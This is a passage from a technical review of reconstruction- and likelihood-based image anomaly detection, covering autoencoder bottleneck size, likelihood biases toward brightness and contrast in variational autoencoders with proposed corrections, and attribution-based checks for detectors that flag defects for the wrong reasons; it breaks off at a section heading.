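Shrinking the code helped a lot on the X-rays but only a little on the MRI slices, and shrinking it too far could make detection much worse. With a code of one number, healthy slices in the Brain Tumor set usually got higher anomaly scores than slices with tumours. A code of four numbers, the best size for the X-rays, would have cut the AUROC on that set from 0.871 to 0.708. Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of healthy MRI slices, which need a larger code.

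They found the best sizes by using the evaluation results, which required images with known anomalies, and call this undesirable. Results from particle physics don't suggest a general rule either. In *Anomaly detection with spiking neural networks for LHC physics* (2025), going from 4 to 12 numbers lowered an ordinary autoencoder's training error but generally worsened its detection. In *Learning the Standard Model Manifold* (2026), detection improved up to 16 numbers, but increasing to 32 helped only marginally.

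### Better reconstructions, worse detection

Developers who have no anomalies to test on often choose the model with the lowest error on held-out normal images. Senellart, Solal and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of this practice in *Mitigating the Reconstruction-Detection Trade-off in VAE-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, using beta-VAEs, which are variational autoencoders whose training objective multiplies the divergence term by a number $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ pulls the codes of all images closer to the same prior, so each code carries less information about its image even though its length stays the same.

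The team trained their models on 545 FDG PET scans from 302 healthy people. These scans show how much glucose each part of the brain takes up. For testing, they artificially lowered the uptake in healthy scans in the pattern typical of Alzheimer's disease, at two levels of severity, so they knew exactly where each anomaly was and what the scan had looked like without it. They trained 12 models, one for each combination of four values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 100 and three code sizes (20, 64 and 256 numbers), and repeated each with five random seeds. The less constrained models reconstructed healthy scans better but detected anomalies worse.

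The results below are from a closer comparison with 64-number codes. The error is the mean squared error on healthy scans, and average precision again measures how well the residual map locates the anomaly.

| Model | Error on healthy scans (× 10⁻³) | Average precision, milder anomalies | Average precision, severe anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 1.14 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| $\beta = 10$ | 1.18 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
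| $\beta = 30$ | 1.24 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| $\beta = 50$ | 1.26 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Sparse VAE | 1.20 | 0.56 | 0.85 |

Choosing $\beta$ by the error on healthy scans would pick $\beta = 1$, the worst detector in the table, because this error only measures how much the network can copy. A network that can copy more tends to have a lower error, and an identity mapping would reduce it to zero. The criterion does not penalise a network for copying anomalies as well. Meissen and colleagues saw the same reversal when their autoencoders with larger codes began to copy the altered circles.

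The trade-off doesn't always hold, since the variant in the last row, which learns which parts of the code are unnecessary, beats $\beta = 30$ on both counts. The effect is also clearer for milder anomalies (0.48 against 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.03 each) than for severe ones, where the gap between $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 50$ is about as large as the variation between training runs. Although a tighter code helped locate simulated anomalies, it made no measurable difference to recognising real patients. All models had an AUROC of about 0.81 for telling 50 patients with Alzheimer's disease from 50 healthy people.

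A larger $\beta$ also did not bring the reconstructions of altered scans closer to the original healthy scans. The error between them rose from 1.66 at $\beta = 1$ to 1.72 at $\beta = 50$. The residual maps still improved, possibly because Senellart and colleagues rescaled them by the usual error at each location, which discounts the blur that a tightly constrained code causes in every reconstruction.

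They also trained the model with $\beta = 10$ from 30 random seeds and compared the codes of healthy and altered scans. The models that restored altered scans best tended to be those whose encoders separated the two groups least. This makes sense for a detector that relies on the residual, because the decoder can reconstruct healthy tissue in place of the lesion only if the altered scan's code is similar to a healthy scan's.

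### Too much range and too little

A code can be too small to detect anomalies well. On the Brain Tumor set, a code of one number does worse than chance. Yamaç and colleagues explain why very small and very large codes both fail by looking at the network's range, the set of all images it can output. They treat each kind of normal image as a subspace, which is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. The ideal range is the union of these subspaces, which contains all the normal images and nothing else.

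Suppose images have two pixels. Normal images have only the left pixel lit, $(a, 0)$, or only the right, $(0, b)$, and an image with both lit is an anomaly. The normal images form two lines. A linear network that copies both lines must also copy every sum of their points. These sums fill the whole plane, so the network reproduces the anomaly $(1, 1)$ perfectly. Yamaç and colleagues call this join blindness, after the join, the smallest subspace that contains all the normal subspaces (here, the two lines).

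If the linear network's code has only one number, and both kinds of normal image are equally common and equally bright, every direction gives the same average training error, so the network may learn the direction (1, 1). It then reconstructs the normal image (1, 0) as (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5, while the anomaly (1, 1) still has an error of zero. A nonlinear network that outputs only the nearest point on either line would give normal images an error of zero and the anomaly an error of 1.

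Yamaç and colleagues trained three networks on toy data of this kind. The linear network with two numbers reconstructed normal and anomalous points about equally well, with average errors of 0.143 and 0.136 and an AUROC of 0.456. The linear network with one number reconstructed both badly, with errors of 1.386 and 1.435 and an AUROC of 0.422. A ReLU network with two numbers had an error of 0.244 on normal points and 1.624 on anomalous points, for an AUROC of 1.000. The two linear networks have nearly the same AUROC, but the first must copy less to fix its failure and the second must copy more.

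Their test on photographs shows the second failure. In addition to the plain autoencoder that copied everything, they ran a variational autoencoder that lost fine detail. It reconstructed clean photographs at 27.6 decibels and strongly blurred ones at 37.0. The squared error on the blurred photographs was about a ninth as large because blur removes the detail that this network can't copy. Over seven tests with blur, its AUROC averaged 0.133, which means it ranked a blurred photograph as more normal than a clean one about 87% of the time.

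They also repeated Bouman and Heskes's experiment with 4s, 5s and 7s as the normal digits. Enlarging the code from two numbers to nine raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.893, so the original code had been too small for those digits, even though the network could already copy some anomalies. In a further analysis of a two-stage version of the network, they set a threshold that about 3% of normal digits exceeded. The image error flagged 96.5% of the 2s and 87.6% of the 8s, but only 12.3% of the 1s and 10.1% of the 9s. The network probably copied the 1s and 9s because a 1 looks much like a 7 and a 9 much like a 4. A single AUROC for all seven anomalous digits does not show that the detector misses most of the 1s and 9s.

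The geometry equates the error with the distance from an image to the nearest point in the network's range. A trained network may not output that point, so its error can be larger than this distance but never smaller. It therefore always makes some error on an anomaly outside its range, but it may also reconstruct a normal image inside the range badly.

### One detector for many products

Both failures become more likely when one network has to handle many products. Yamaç and colleagues show this for a linear network trained on $M$ equally common kinds of normal image. Suppose all kinds vary along some shared directions with variance $\sigma_W^2$, and each kind also varies along directions of its own with variance $\sigma_C^2$. Only one image in $M$ varies along any of those private directions, so their variance in the pooled data is just $\sigma_C^2/M$. If the code is too small for everything,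 the network keeps the shared directions first whenever

$$\sigma_W^2 > \frac{\sigma_C^2}{M}.$$

Overall brightness could be such a shared direction, and the printed label on one type of bottle could be a private one. The anomaly score would then rise with normal variation in the label but not with changes in brightness. Enlarging the code to fix this also gives the network more capacity to copy defects.

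Tang and colleagues measured the copying on Real-IAD, a dataset with 30 kinds of industrial objects. Their detector reconstructs features from a pretrained network instead of pixels. Without a bottleneck, its training error fell almost to zero, and the average score was 0.024 for normal images and 0.029 for anomalous ones. The image-level AUROC was still 0.847, because a small but consistent difference is enough for ranking. A narrow, noisy bottleneck and a redesigned decoder together raised the AUROC to 0.908.

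*BoRAD* (Hoang, Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) addresses both copying and the opposite problem, in which the network rebuilds one product with the appearance of another. On MVTec AD, its training method reduced a measure of how closely the network copies anomalous features from 0.914 to 0.887, and raised the average of seven detection measures from 85.2% to 86.2%. The detector therefore still copies most of what it copied before, and it already scored well before the change.

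## How a variational autoencoder's likelihood favours some brightness and contrast levels

A variational autoencoder that scores images by likelihood can give two images very different anomaly scores, even if it reconstructs both perfectly, just because one is mid-grey and the other nearly black.

Many detectors built on these networks use such a score. They estimate $\log p(x)$, the log-probability of the image under the model, and flag images for which it is low. The exact value is out of reach, so the detector draws $K$ codes from the encoder's distribution and averages over them:

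$$\log p(x) \approx \log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p(x|z_k)\,p(z_k)}{q(z_k|x)}.$$

The factor $p(x|z_k)$ measures how well the reconstruction from code $z_k$ fits the image, and its value depends on the probability distribution that the designer assumes for the pixels. Plain squared error is a simplified version of the same score. *Anomaly scores for generative models* (Šmídl, Bím and Pevný, 2019) shows that using squared error amounts to assuming Gaussian pixels and replacing the average over codes with the encoder's most probable code.

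### What a perfect copy scores

One common choice is the Bernoulli distribution, which describes a coin that comes up 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise. The decoder outputs a number $\hat{x}$ between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the formula treats it as the probability that the pixel is white. The log-likelihood of an image is the sum of one term per pixel, which for a pixel of value $x$ is

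$$x\log\hat{x} + (1-x)\log(1-\hat{x}).$$

Strictly, the Bernoulli likelihood only makes sense for pixels that are exactly black or white. Yong, Pearce and Brintrup (2021) note in *Bayesian Autoencoders* that researchers commonly use it for grey pixels too.

For a given pixel value $x$, the expression is highest when $\hat{x} = x$, where it equals

$$x\log x + (1-x)\log(1-x).$$

This value is 0 for black and white pixels and falls to $\log 0.5 \approx -0.693$ for mid-grey ones. Suppose the network perfectly copies two images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, one with every pixel at 0.5 (grey) and the other with every pixel at 0.05 (dark). The grey image scores $784 \times (-0.693) \approx -543$ nats (units of natural-log probability), and the dark one scores $784 \times (-0.199) \approx -156$ nats. The dark image therefore looks far more normal, by 388 nats.

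A very poor copy of the dark image can score the same as a perfect copy of the grey one. If the decoder outputs 0.5 at every pixel of the dark image, each pixel is off by 0.45, but the score is again $784 \times \log 0.5 \approx -543$.

The formula is easier to interpret when split into two parts. For each pixel,

$$x\log\hat{x} + (1-x)\log(1-\hat{x}) = \big[x\log x + (1-x)\log(1-x)\big] - d(x,\hat{x}),$$

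where $d(x,\hat{x}) = x\log\frac{x}{\hat{x}} + (1-x)\log\frac{1-x}{1-\hat{x}}$ is zero for a perfect copy and positive otherwise. Only $d$ depends on the reconstruction. The bracket depends on the image alone, so no amount of training can change it.

The continuous Bernoulli distribution adds a normalising constant that makes the formula valid for grey values, but this constant also increases the bias. A perfect copy of the grey image now scores 0 nats, and a perfect copy of the dark one scores about 1,565. The scores differ because the density can concentrate near black, whereas a continuous Bernoulli with a mean of 0.5 is uniform over the whole range.

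A Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$ doesn't have this problem. A perfect copy scores $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$ at every pixel, whatever the pixel's value. With $\sigma = 1$, both 784-pixel images score about −720 nats. If the decoder instead estimates $\sigma$ for each pixel, perfect copies can again score differently.

### Digits that score as more normal than clothes

Researchers discovered the problem by training a model on one dataset and testing it on another. Images from the second dataset are called outliers here because they differ from the training images as a whole, rather than having a local defect. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained several types of model on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) and tested them on MNIST (handwritten digits). They also trained models on CIFAR-10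 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles) and tested them on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). In both cases, the variational autoencoders gave higher likelihoods to the outliers than to the kind of image they were trained on.

Nalisnick and colleagues report likelihoods for Glow, a model that transforms images reversibly, which allows their likelihood to be computed exactly. The results are in bits per dimension, the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means a more probable image. Unseen clothes scored 2.958 and digits 1.833, while CIFAR-10 photographs scored 3.464 and house numbers 2.389.

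"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" traces the gap in likelihood, for a restricted type of Glow, to the average and variance of the pixel values and the curvature of the model's log-density. Variance matters even in a simple case. If the model were a Gaussian centred on some average image, any images closer to that average than the training images are would score higher, whatever they showed.

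An image's background also affects its likelihood. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied PixelCNN++, a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it. Its likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels in an image, and a map of each pixel's contribution showed that the background dominated the total. Images of digits have more black background than images of clothes, so they scored as more normal.

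Yong and colleagues tested how much of this comes from the pixel distribution by training the same autoencoders with three different distributions. The table gives the AUROC of the variational autoencoder's likelihood for distinguishing outliers from the kind of image it was trained on.

| Trained on | Outliers | Bernoulli | Continuous Bernoulli | Fixed Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.393 | 0.301 | 0.987 |
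| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.455 | 0.435 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.604 | 0.609 | 0.045 |

The first row is strong evidence that the formula causes the failure on clothes and digits, because only the assumed distribution changed. When Yong and colleagues trained on digits and tested on clothes, the AUROC was at least 0.999 with all three distributions. The bias towards black helped the detector in that test, so someone who ran only that test would have concluded that the Bernoulli score works.

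The last row shows that the Gaussian removes only one source of bias. Yong and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 models had learned to copy any input, including house numbers. Copying alone would give an AUROC near 0.5, so 0.045 means the house numbers had consistently smaller errors than the photographs. This is probably because house numbers, like the blurred photographs in Yamaç and colleagues' test, contain less fine detail.

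### Intensity and contrast

Chauhan, Mohan U and colleagues (2021) measured the bias directly in *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods*. Their variational autoencoder for Fashion-MNIST used the continuous Bernoulli distribution and again gave digits higher likelihoods than clothes. Among the clothes, pictures with many black pixels had the highest likelihoods and pictures with many grey ones had the lowest. They then fed the network uniform images ranging from black to white. The likelihood was high for images near black or white and low for mid-grey ones. The curve for perfect copies had nearly the same shape, so most of the bias came from the term that depends on the image alone.

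Contrast had a similar effect. A model trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, gave the highest likelihoods to faces that stood out sharply from a dark background and the lowest to low-contrast faces. It also gave high likelihoods to German traffic signs, which were not in its training data.

The bias towards high contrast follows from the bias against grey. Suppose half the pixels of a 784-pixel image are 0.1 and half are 0.9. A perfect copy scores −255 nats with a Bernoulli decoder. If the two halves are instead 0.4 and 0.6, the average brightness is still 0.5, but a perfect copy scores −528 nats.

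Chauhan and colleagues repeated the tests with a categorical decoder, which outputs a separate probability for each of the 256 possible pixel values. In theory it has no such bias, because it could always give the correct value a probability of 1, but the U-shaped curve appeared again. The trained decoder spreads its probability over several neighbouring values. For a mid-grey pixel it can spread in both directions, but for a nearly black pixel there are no values below 0 to spread to, so more of the probability goes to the correct value.

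The contrast bias, however, reversed. High-contrast images now scored as less normal than low-contrast ones because the network reconstructed them worse, as expected of a network that blurs edges. So two detectors trained on the same images can have opposite contrast biases depending on a setting that many users would consider a technical detail.

### Subtracting the bias

The correction that Chauhan and colleagues propose has two steps, and neither uses any outliers.

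They begin by stretching the contrast of every training and test image. Let $P_5$ and $P_{95}$ be the values that 5% and 95% of the image's pixels fall below. Each pixel becomes

$$x_i' = \min\left(\max\left(0, \frac{x_i - P_5}{P_{95} - P_5}\right), 1\right).$$

If $P_5 = 0.3$ and $P_{95} = 0.7$, a pixel at 0.4 becomes 0.25, and everything above 0.7 becomes 1.

After training, they estimate the log-likelihood of a test image and subtract the score of a perfect copy:

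$$\log p^{c}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p(x\,|\,\hat{x} = x).$$

With a Bernoulli decoder, this correction subtracts the bracketed term in the earlier formula, leaving the reconstruction penalty $d$ and the terms for the code. The continuous Bernoulli has no such simple expression for the likelihood of a perfect copy, so its value is found by numerical search. For a categorical decoder, the bias is instead measured by running the training images through the network and averaging, for each of the 256 pixel values, the probability it gives to the correct value. The logarithms of these averages give the amount to subtract for a new image.

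On Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, the corrected score reached an AUROC of 1. Yong and colleagues got 0.301 with a similar network and the same pixel distribution, which suggests roughly what the AUROC was before the correction. For the portraits, the correction raised the AUROC against four other sets of photographs from 0.47–0.79 to 0.85–0.88. The portraits that scored as least normal after the correction were visibly unusual, with headgear or odd backgrounds.

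Contrast stretching accounts for much of the improvement on colour images. When Chauhan and colleagues left it out, accuracy on these images was clearly lower, and stretching only the test images was enough to raise it. Training on images with artificially varied brightness and contrast did little or made detection slightly worse. This fits the analysis above, since more varied training images don't change the score of a perfect copy.

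The correction failed on CIFAR-10, where the AUROC stayed between 0.37 and 0.66 except against random noise. Chauhan and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the photographs, in which objects appear in many different positions. Networks trained on a single category, such as frogs or ships, scored 0.06 to 0.20 higher on average, but still lower than on other datasets.

They also found that the corrected likelihood depends heavily on position. It dropped when they shifted traffic signs by up to 10 pixels in images 32 pixels wide, turned portraits upside down or rotated cars by 90 degrees. Although an upside-down face is arguably an anomaly, shifting a traffic sign does not make it one.

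### Background models, file size and re-encoding

Several earlier remedies also subtract an estimate of the bias. Ren and colleagues estimate it with a second model. They train this background model on copies of the training images in which they have replaced some of the pixels at random, usually 10 to 20%. The changes destroy the shapes of the objects but leave the general statistics of the background. The score is the likelihood ratio

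$$\log p_{\theta}(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the main model and $\theta_0$ for the background model. If both predict the background equally well, it cancels out. With PixelCNN++, the AUROC rose from 0.091 to 0.996 on clothes against digits, and from 0.095 to about 0.93 on CIFAR-10 against house numbers. Ren and colleagues chose the settings using other sets of outliers, though they say that simulated outliers would also do.

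Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, argue that the underlying cause is complexity. When they simplified images of random noise by averaging over larger and larger blocks, the likelihood rose steadily. They then measured each image's complexity by its size after lossless compression, as in a PNG file. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was −0.9 or stronger. Ranking images by PNG size alone gave an AUROC of 0.077 for house numbers, almost the same as the 0.083 from Glow's likelihood.

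Their score subtracts the compressed size $L(x)$ from the negative log-likelihood, both in bits per dimension:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x).$$

A simple image has a high likelihood but also a small file, so the two effects offset each other. The AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.083 to 0.950. But the result depends on the compression format. For Glow trained on clothes and tested on digits, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG 2000.

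In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) tested a variational autoencoder, which neither team did, and found serious failures. They therefore proposed their own score, likelihood regret. They freeze the decoder, adjust the encoder separately for each test image to maximise that image's likelihood, and use the improvement in likelihood as the score. The improvement is small for a familiar image because the encoder's initial output is already close to the best, but it may be large for an unfamiliar image if the initial output is poor.

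With a Bernoulli decoder, the brightness bias cancels out of this score because the term that depends only on the image is the same before and after the adjustment. The decoder must stay frozen during the adjustment. When Xiao and colleagues adjusted it as well, the network could fit any image, and the AUROC for digits fell from 0.988 to 0.124.

The table gives their AUROC results for variational autoencoders with categorical decoders.

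| Trained on | Outliers | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | File size (PNG) | File size (JPEG 2000) | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.201 | 0.924 | 0.946 | 0.553 | 0.988 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.453 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.193 | 0.265 | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.465 | 0.447 | 0.641 | 0.564 | 0.714 |
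| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.054 | 0.994 |

With a variational autoencoder, the likelihood ratio failed on images of house numbers, although it had worked well on them with PixelCNN++. Xiao and colleagues explain that the ratio relies on a sharp pixel-by-pixel contrast between the main model and the background model. A variational autoencoder compresses the whole image into a short code, which smooths out that contrast.

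The file-size correction failed on random noise, which the plain likelihood detects perfectly. In a variational autoencoder, noise averages 5.98 bits per dimension and CIFAR-10 photographs average 4.12, a much smaller gap than in Glow or PixelCNN++. Uniform noise compresses to about 8 bits per dimension, and subtracting this gives it a corrected score of about −2. A photograph with the average likelihood scores as more anomalous than noise if it compresses to less than about 6.1 bits per dimension.

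Likelihood regret had no such collapse, but it was weak against CelebA and against LSUN, a set of scene photographs (0.691). It is also slow. Chauhan and colleagues report that their own correction is 50 to 100 times faster, with equal or better average accuracy. Each of these comparisons comes from a team promoting its own method.

Another approach flags images whose likelihood is far from the average in either direction, on the theory that normal images have typical likelihoods. Serrà and colleagues tried a simple version with Glow trained on CIFAR-10, and it detected house numbers well (0.845) but celebrity faces worse than chance (0.458). The approach doesn't remove a brightness shortcut either, because an unusually dark image still gets a high anomaly score when its likelihood is too high. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021) also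 disputes the theory behind the approach.

The basic problem remained after these proposals. In *Vacant Holes for Unsupervised Detection of the Outliers in Compact Latent Representation*, Glazunov and Zarras (2023) still describe density estimates as failing to detect outliers, and instead look for empty regions among the latent codes. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) also treats the strong link between likelihood and compressibility as established.

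### From whole datasets to small defects

Images of digits and clothes differ in almost every pixel, while images of a scratched part and an intact one may differ in only ten. Suppose a part photographed at 28 × 28 pixels has a uniform brightness of 0.20, and a Bernoulli decoder reproduces it perfectly and replaces any mark with 0.20. The table shows how three changes to the image affect the reconstruction term. A negative number means the change makes the image look more anomalous.

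| Change to the image | Change in log-likelihood | Change after subtracting the perfect-copy score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image brightens to 0.21, and the network copies it perfectly | −10.6 nats | 0 |
| A grey mark of 10 pixels at 0.50 | −4.2 nats | −2.2 nats |
| A black mark of 10 pixels at 0 | +2.8 nats | −2.2 nats |

Without the correction, a barely visible change in lighting affects the score more than twice as much as the grey mark does. The black mark even makes the part look more normal, because black pixels score so well, although the network has removed the mark completely from its reconstruction. A detector like this would tend to miss holes and dark cracks in grey parts.

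The subtraction fixes both errors in this example, so the argument for it also applies to small defects. It can't recover a mark that the network copies, because $d$ is then zero. It also doesn't remove ordinary reconstruction error. If the network reconstructed the whole part about 0.03 too bright, the penalty would be about as large as for either mark.

Contrast stretching is riskier because it can erase anomalies. With $P_5 = 0.3$ and $P_{95} = 0.7$, a bright spot at 0.9 on a surface at 0.7 vanishes because both values become 1. A small bright lesion on bright tissue could also disappear, since it may lie entirely within the brightest 5% of pixels. Stretching also hides anomalies that are changes in brightness or contrast, such as faded print. It makes sense only where brightness and contrast are irrelevant to whether an image is anomalous.

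The other remedies also have weaknesses here. A scratch adds detail, which makes the compressed file larger, so the file-size correction can cancel part of the scratch's signal. Likelihood regret measures how much a better code would raise the image's likelihood. If no code lets the decoder draw the scratch, adjusting the code leaves the error there about the same, and the regret may be small. A residual map, however, shows this kind of scratch most clearly.

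The published tests give little evidence of how often these problems would occur. In their closest test to a subtle anomaly, Chauhan and colleagues added noise to otherwise normal images at five levels of severity. Their correction helped in most cases, and usually more as the noise got stronger, but the noise covered the whole image. They suggest that the method would suit MRI and retinal scans, where anatomy appears in consistent positions, but leave this for future work. Consistent positions would avoid the failure they saw on CIFAR-10, but this dependence on position means that an intact part lying slightly askew on a conveyor belt could set off a false alarm.

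## Explaining the score and comparing it with the real defect

A high AUROC shows that a detector ranks defective images above intact ones, but not which parts of the images produce that ranking. To find out, a tester can divide each image's anomaly score among the image's pixels or regions. The result is called an attribution and is usually drawn as a heat map. If the dataset has ground-truth masks, the tester can then look for possible cases of the Clever Hans effect, which are images that the detector flags correctly even though most of the attribution lies outside the mask.

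### Three detectors and the Clever Hans score

Kauffmann and colleagues ran this test on the MVTec AD photographs and on MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as fog, blur or an added zigzag line. They compared three types of detector. The first was an autoencoder that compressed each digit to 64 numbers and each photograph to 512. The second, a kernel density estimator, gives an image a high score if its pixels differ greatly from those of all the training images. The third, a deep one-class model, runs the image through a network already trained to classify other images and measures how far the resulting features lie from a central point. The team tuned only this third detector on a validation set that included some anomalies, which gave it an advantage.

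For the attributions they used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the score and passes it backwards through the model, dividing it at each layer among the inputs that produced it. They then measured how well the attribution $R$ matches the mask $G$ by cosine similarity, treating both as lists of pixel values:

$$\cos(R, G) = \frac{R \cdot G}{\|R\|\,\|G\|}.$$

The similarity is 1 if the attribution is spread evenly inside the mask and is zero elsewhere, and 0 if all of it lies outside the mask. The Clever Hans score is the AUROC minus this similarity, with both on a scale of 0 to 100. On bottles, the autoencoder had an AUROC of 95.0 and a Clever Hans score of 69.1, so its similarity was only 95.0 − 69.1 = 25.9.

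For each detector, the table lists the three MVTec AD categories with the highest Clever Hans scores. The last column follows from the other two.

| Detector | Category | AUROC | Clever Hans score | Explanation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 69.1 | 25.9 |
| Autoencoder | Grid | 74.6 | 66.4 | 8.2 |
| Autoencoder | Wood | 88.5 | 64.8 | 23.7 |
| Kernel density | Wood | 94.7 | 62.6 | 32.1 |
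| Kernel density | Grid | 71.7 | 61.4 | 10.3 |
| Kernel density | Zipper | 61.4 | 53.7 | 7.7 |
| Deep one-class | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 76.0 | 20.4 |
| Deep one-class | Screw | 86.9 | 75.3 | 11.6 |
| Deep one-class | Zipper | 92.4 | 74.9 | 17.5 |

Bottles were also the autoencoder's best category. Its AUROC averaged only 63 over all 15 categories and was below 50 on four of them.

The individual heat maps fail to match the real defects in different ways. One kind of damage in MNIST-C reduces a digit to its outline, so the inside of each stroke turns from white to black. The autoencoder detected this damage perfectly, but its attribution covered only the outline and not the changed interior. In the kernel density estimator's heat map, the grain of a wooden board outweighed the small holes that were the actual defect. The deep one-class model flagged an open zipper mostly because of the border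 between the fabric and the white background.

### Problems with the score

The Clever Hans score subtracts two quantities with different chance levels. An AUROC of 50 is chance, but the chance level of the cosine similarity depends on the size of the defect. If an attribution is spread evenly over an image of $N$ pixels and the mask covers a share $f$ of them, the similarity is

$$\frac{fN}{\sqrt{fN}\,\sqrt{N}} = \sqrt{f}.$$

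An uninformative attribution therefore scores 10 out of 100 when the defect covers 1% of the image and 50 when it covers 25%.

Tritscher, Krause and Hotho (2023), in *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection*, compared random noise with the masks of the grid category, which shows wire mesh. The noise had a pixel-level AUROC of 50.2 and a cosine similarity of 6.3. A detector that guesses at random and has a random attribution would therefore get a Clever Hans score of about 44 on this category, even though it has no above-chance accuracy that a shortcut could explain. The autoencoder's score of 66.4 on grid is less striking when compared with that baseline.

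Even a good attribution can have a low cosine similarity. Tritscher and colleagues' best attribution on grid ranked defective pixels above normal ones with an AUROC of 96.2, but its similarity was 34.5. If the detector's own AUROC were also 96.2, its Clever Hans score would be 61.7, nearly as high as the autoencoder's. This comparison is rough because they explained a different type of detector.

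A further problem is that the attribution divides up the whole score, while the ranking depends on how scores differ between images. The earlier image of 128 × 128 pixels has a defect of 100 pixels with a residual of 0.30 and an ordinary error of 0.05 elsewhere. If every image, intact or defective, also has an edge of 200 pixels with a residual of 0.30, the summed squared error is 58.5 for intact images and 67.2 for defective ones. The AUROC is then perfect, and only the defect separates the two groups. But the edge contributes twice as much to the score as the defect does. The cosine similarity is 0.57 and the Clever Hans score is 43, although the detector uses no shortcut.

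The Clever Hans score can also miss a shortcut. Without the edge, the ordinary error makes up 82% of the defective image's score, but the similarity is still 0.94 because cosine similarity gives most weight to the largest values. Suppose the intact test images happen to have an ordinary error of 0.04 instead of 0.05. Most of the gap between the defective and intact images then comes from this chance difference, which is a shortcut, yet the Clever Hans score is only 6.

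Comparing each attribution with the usual attribution on intact images would help with both problems. It would cancel out any edge contribution that is the same in every image and show when the background contributes more in the defective images.

### Model structure or test data

Kauffmann and colleagues trace the mismatches to the structure of each model. In an image with many thousands of pixels, the distances from a new image to the various training images become nearly equal. The kernel density score then behaves like the squared distance to the average training image $\bar{x}$,

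$$o(x) \approx \|x - \bar{x}\|^2 + \text{constant}.$$

Averaging many boards smooths out the grain, so every stripe of a new board differs from the average, and the stripes cover far more pixels than a few holes. In the deep one-class model, the pretrained network enlarges some differences between images and shrinks others, including some that could make up an anomaly. The autoencoder may reconstruct an unusual image as something far from any real image, and the residual may then have no meaningful connection with the anomaly.

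*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) also examines the kernel density estimator on wood, but gives a different explanation. In its example, the defect is a liquid stain, but the attribution again follows the vertical stripes. The review concludes that the high AUROC must come from a spurious correlation in the test set between the model's response to stripes and the presence of defects.

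The structure of the model explains why stripes make up so much of the score, but stripes can raise the AUROC only if they contribute more in the defective images of that test set than in the intact ones. The review's "must" is too strong, since the edge example shows that a small defect can determine the ranking even when a large, constant contribution is added to every score. Finding out whether the stripes raise the AUROC would require comparing their contributions in intact and defective boards.

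### Averaging the three detectors

Because the detectors had different weaknesses, Kauffmann and colleagues combined them. They rescaled each detector's score to mean 0 and variance 1 on the training images, then averaged the three scores. The combination had a lower AUROC than the deep one-class model alone, which averaged 88 across the categories, but it had a lower Clever Hans score. They ranked it first when they considered both measures, so its rank depends on how heavily the Clever Hans score is weighted. The combined detector's attributions covered more kinds of features and overlapped the defects more often, but were still relatively far from the masks.

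Averaging reduces any effect that appears in only one detector, whether it comes from a nuisance feature or a defect. Suppose a scratch raises one detector's score by 3 standard deviations and leaves the other two unchanged. The average rises by 1. If the three scores vary independently on normal images, the standard deviation of their average is $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$, so the scratch stands out by only 1.7 standard deviations. A nuisance feature that raises all three scores by 3 still raises the average by 3.

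### Hazelnuts and screws

Rashid and colleagues applied the test to their hybrid of a variational autoencoder and a discriminator, using the hazelnut and screw categories of MVTec AD. They reduced the images to 128 × 128 pixels and trained with small rotations, shifts, zooms and brightness changes, partly to make the model less sensitive to light and shadow. The detector's accuracies were 90% and 80%, but these figures don't show whether the defects caused its correct alarms.

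They used two general attribution methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) divides an image into regions, switches off random subsets of them, and fits a linear formula that predicts the model's output from which regions remain. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) uses the Shapley value from game theory, which scores each feature by how much the output changes when that feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. Both methods used 5,000 altered versions of each image, and LIME used 100 regions.

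To compare an attribution with a mask, Rashid and colleagues counted a pixel as marked if its value exceeded a cut-off, which they chose separately for each image to maximise the IoU. This gives a best case that nobody could reach without the mask. A low IoU is therefore more informative than a high one, because it means that no cut-off would make the attribution fit the defect.

Some poor results came from LIME itself. For a hazelnut with a small hole at its centre, LIME gave high values to the nut's border. When the team used the mask to give the hole its own region, the attribution mostly moved to the hole. In other cases, LIME and SHAP identified the same wrong place. For a hazelnut with a cut in its shell, both pointed to the top of the image, where the reconstruction was poor. For one of the four misexplained screws, both gave low values to the damaged side of the thread.

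The team found these cases by inspecting the images, but did not report how many there were in total among the 62 hazelnuts and 97 screws that the detector correctly flagged.

### What the attributions contain

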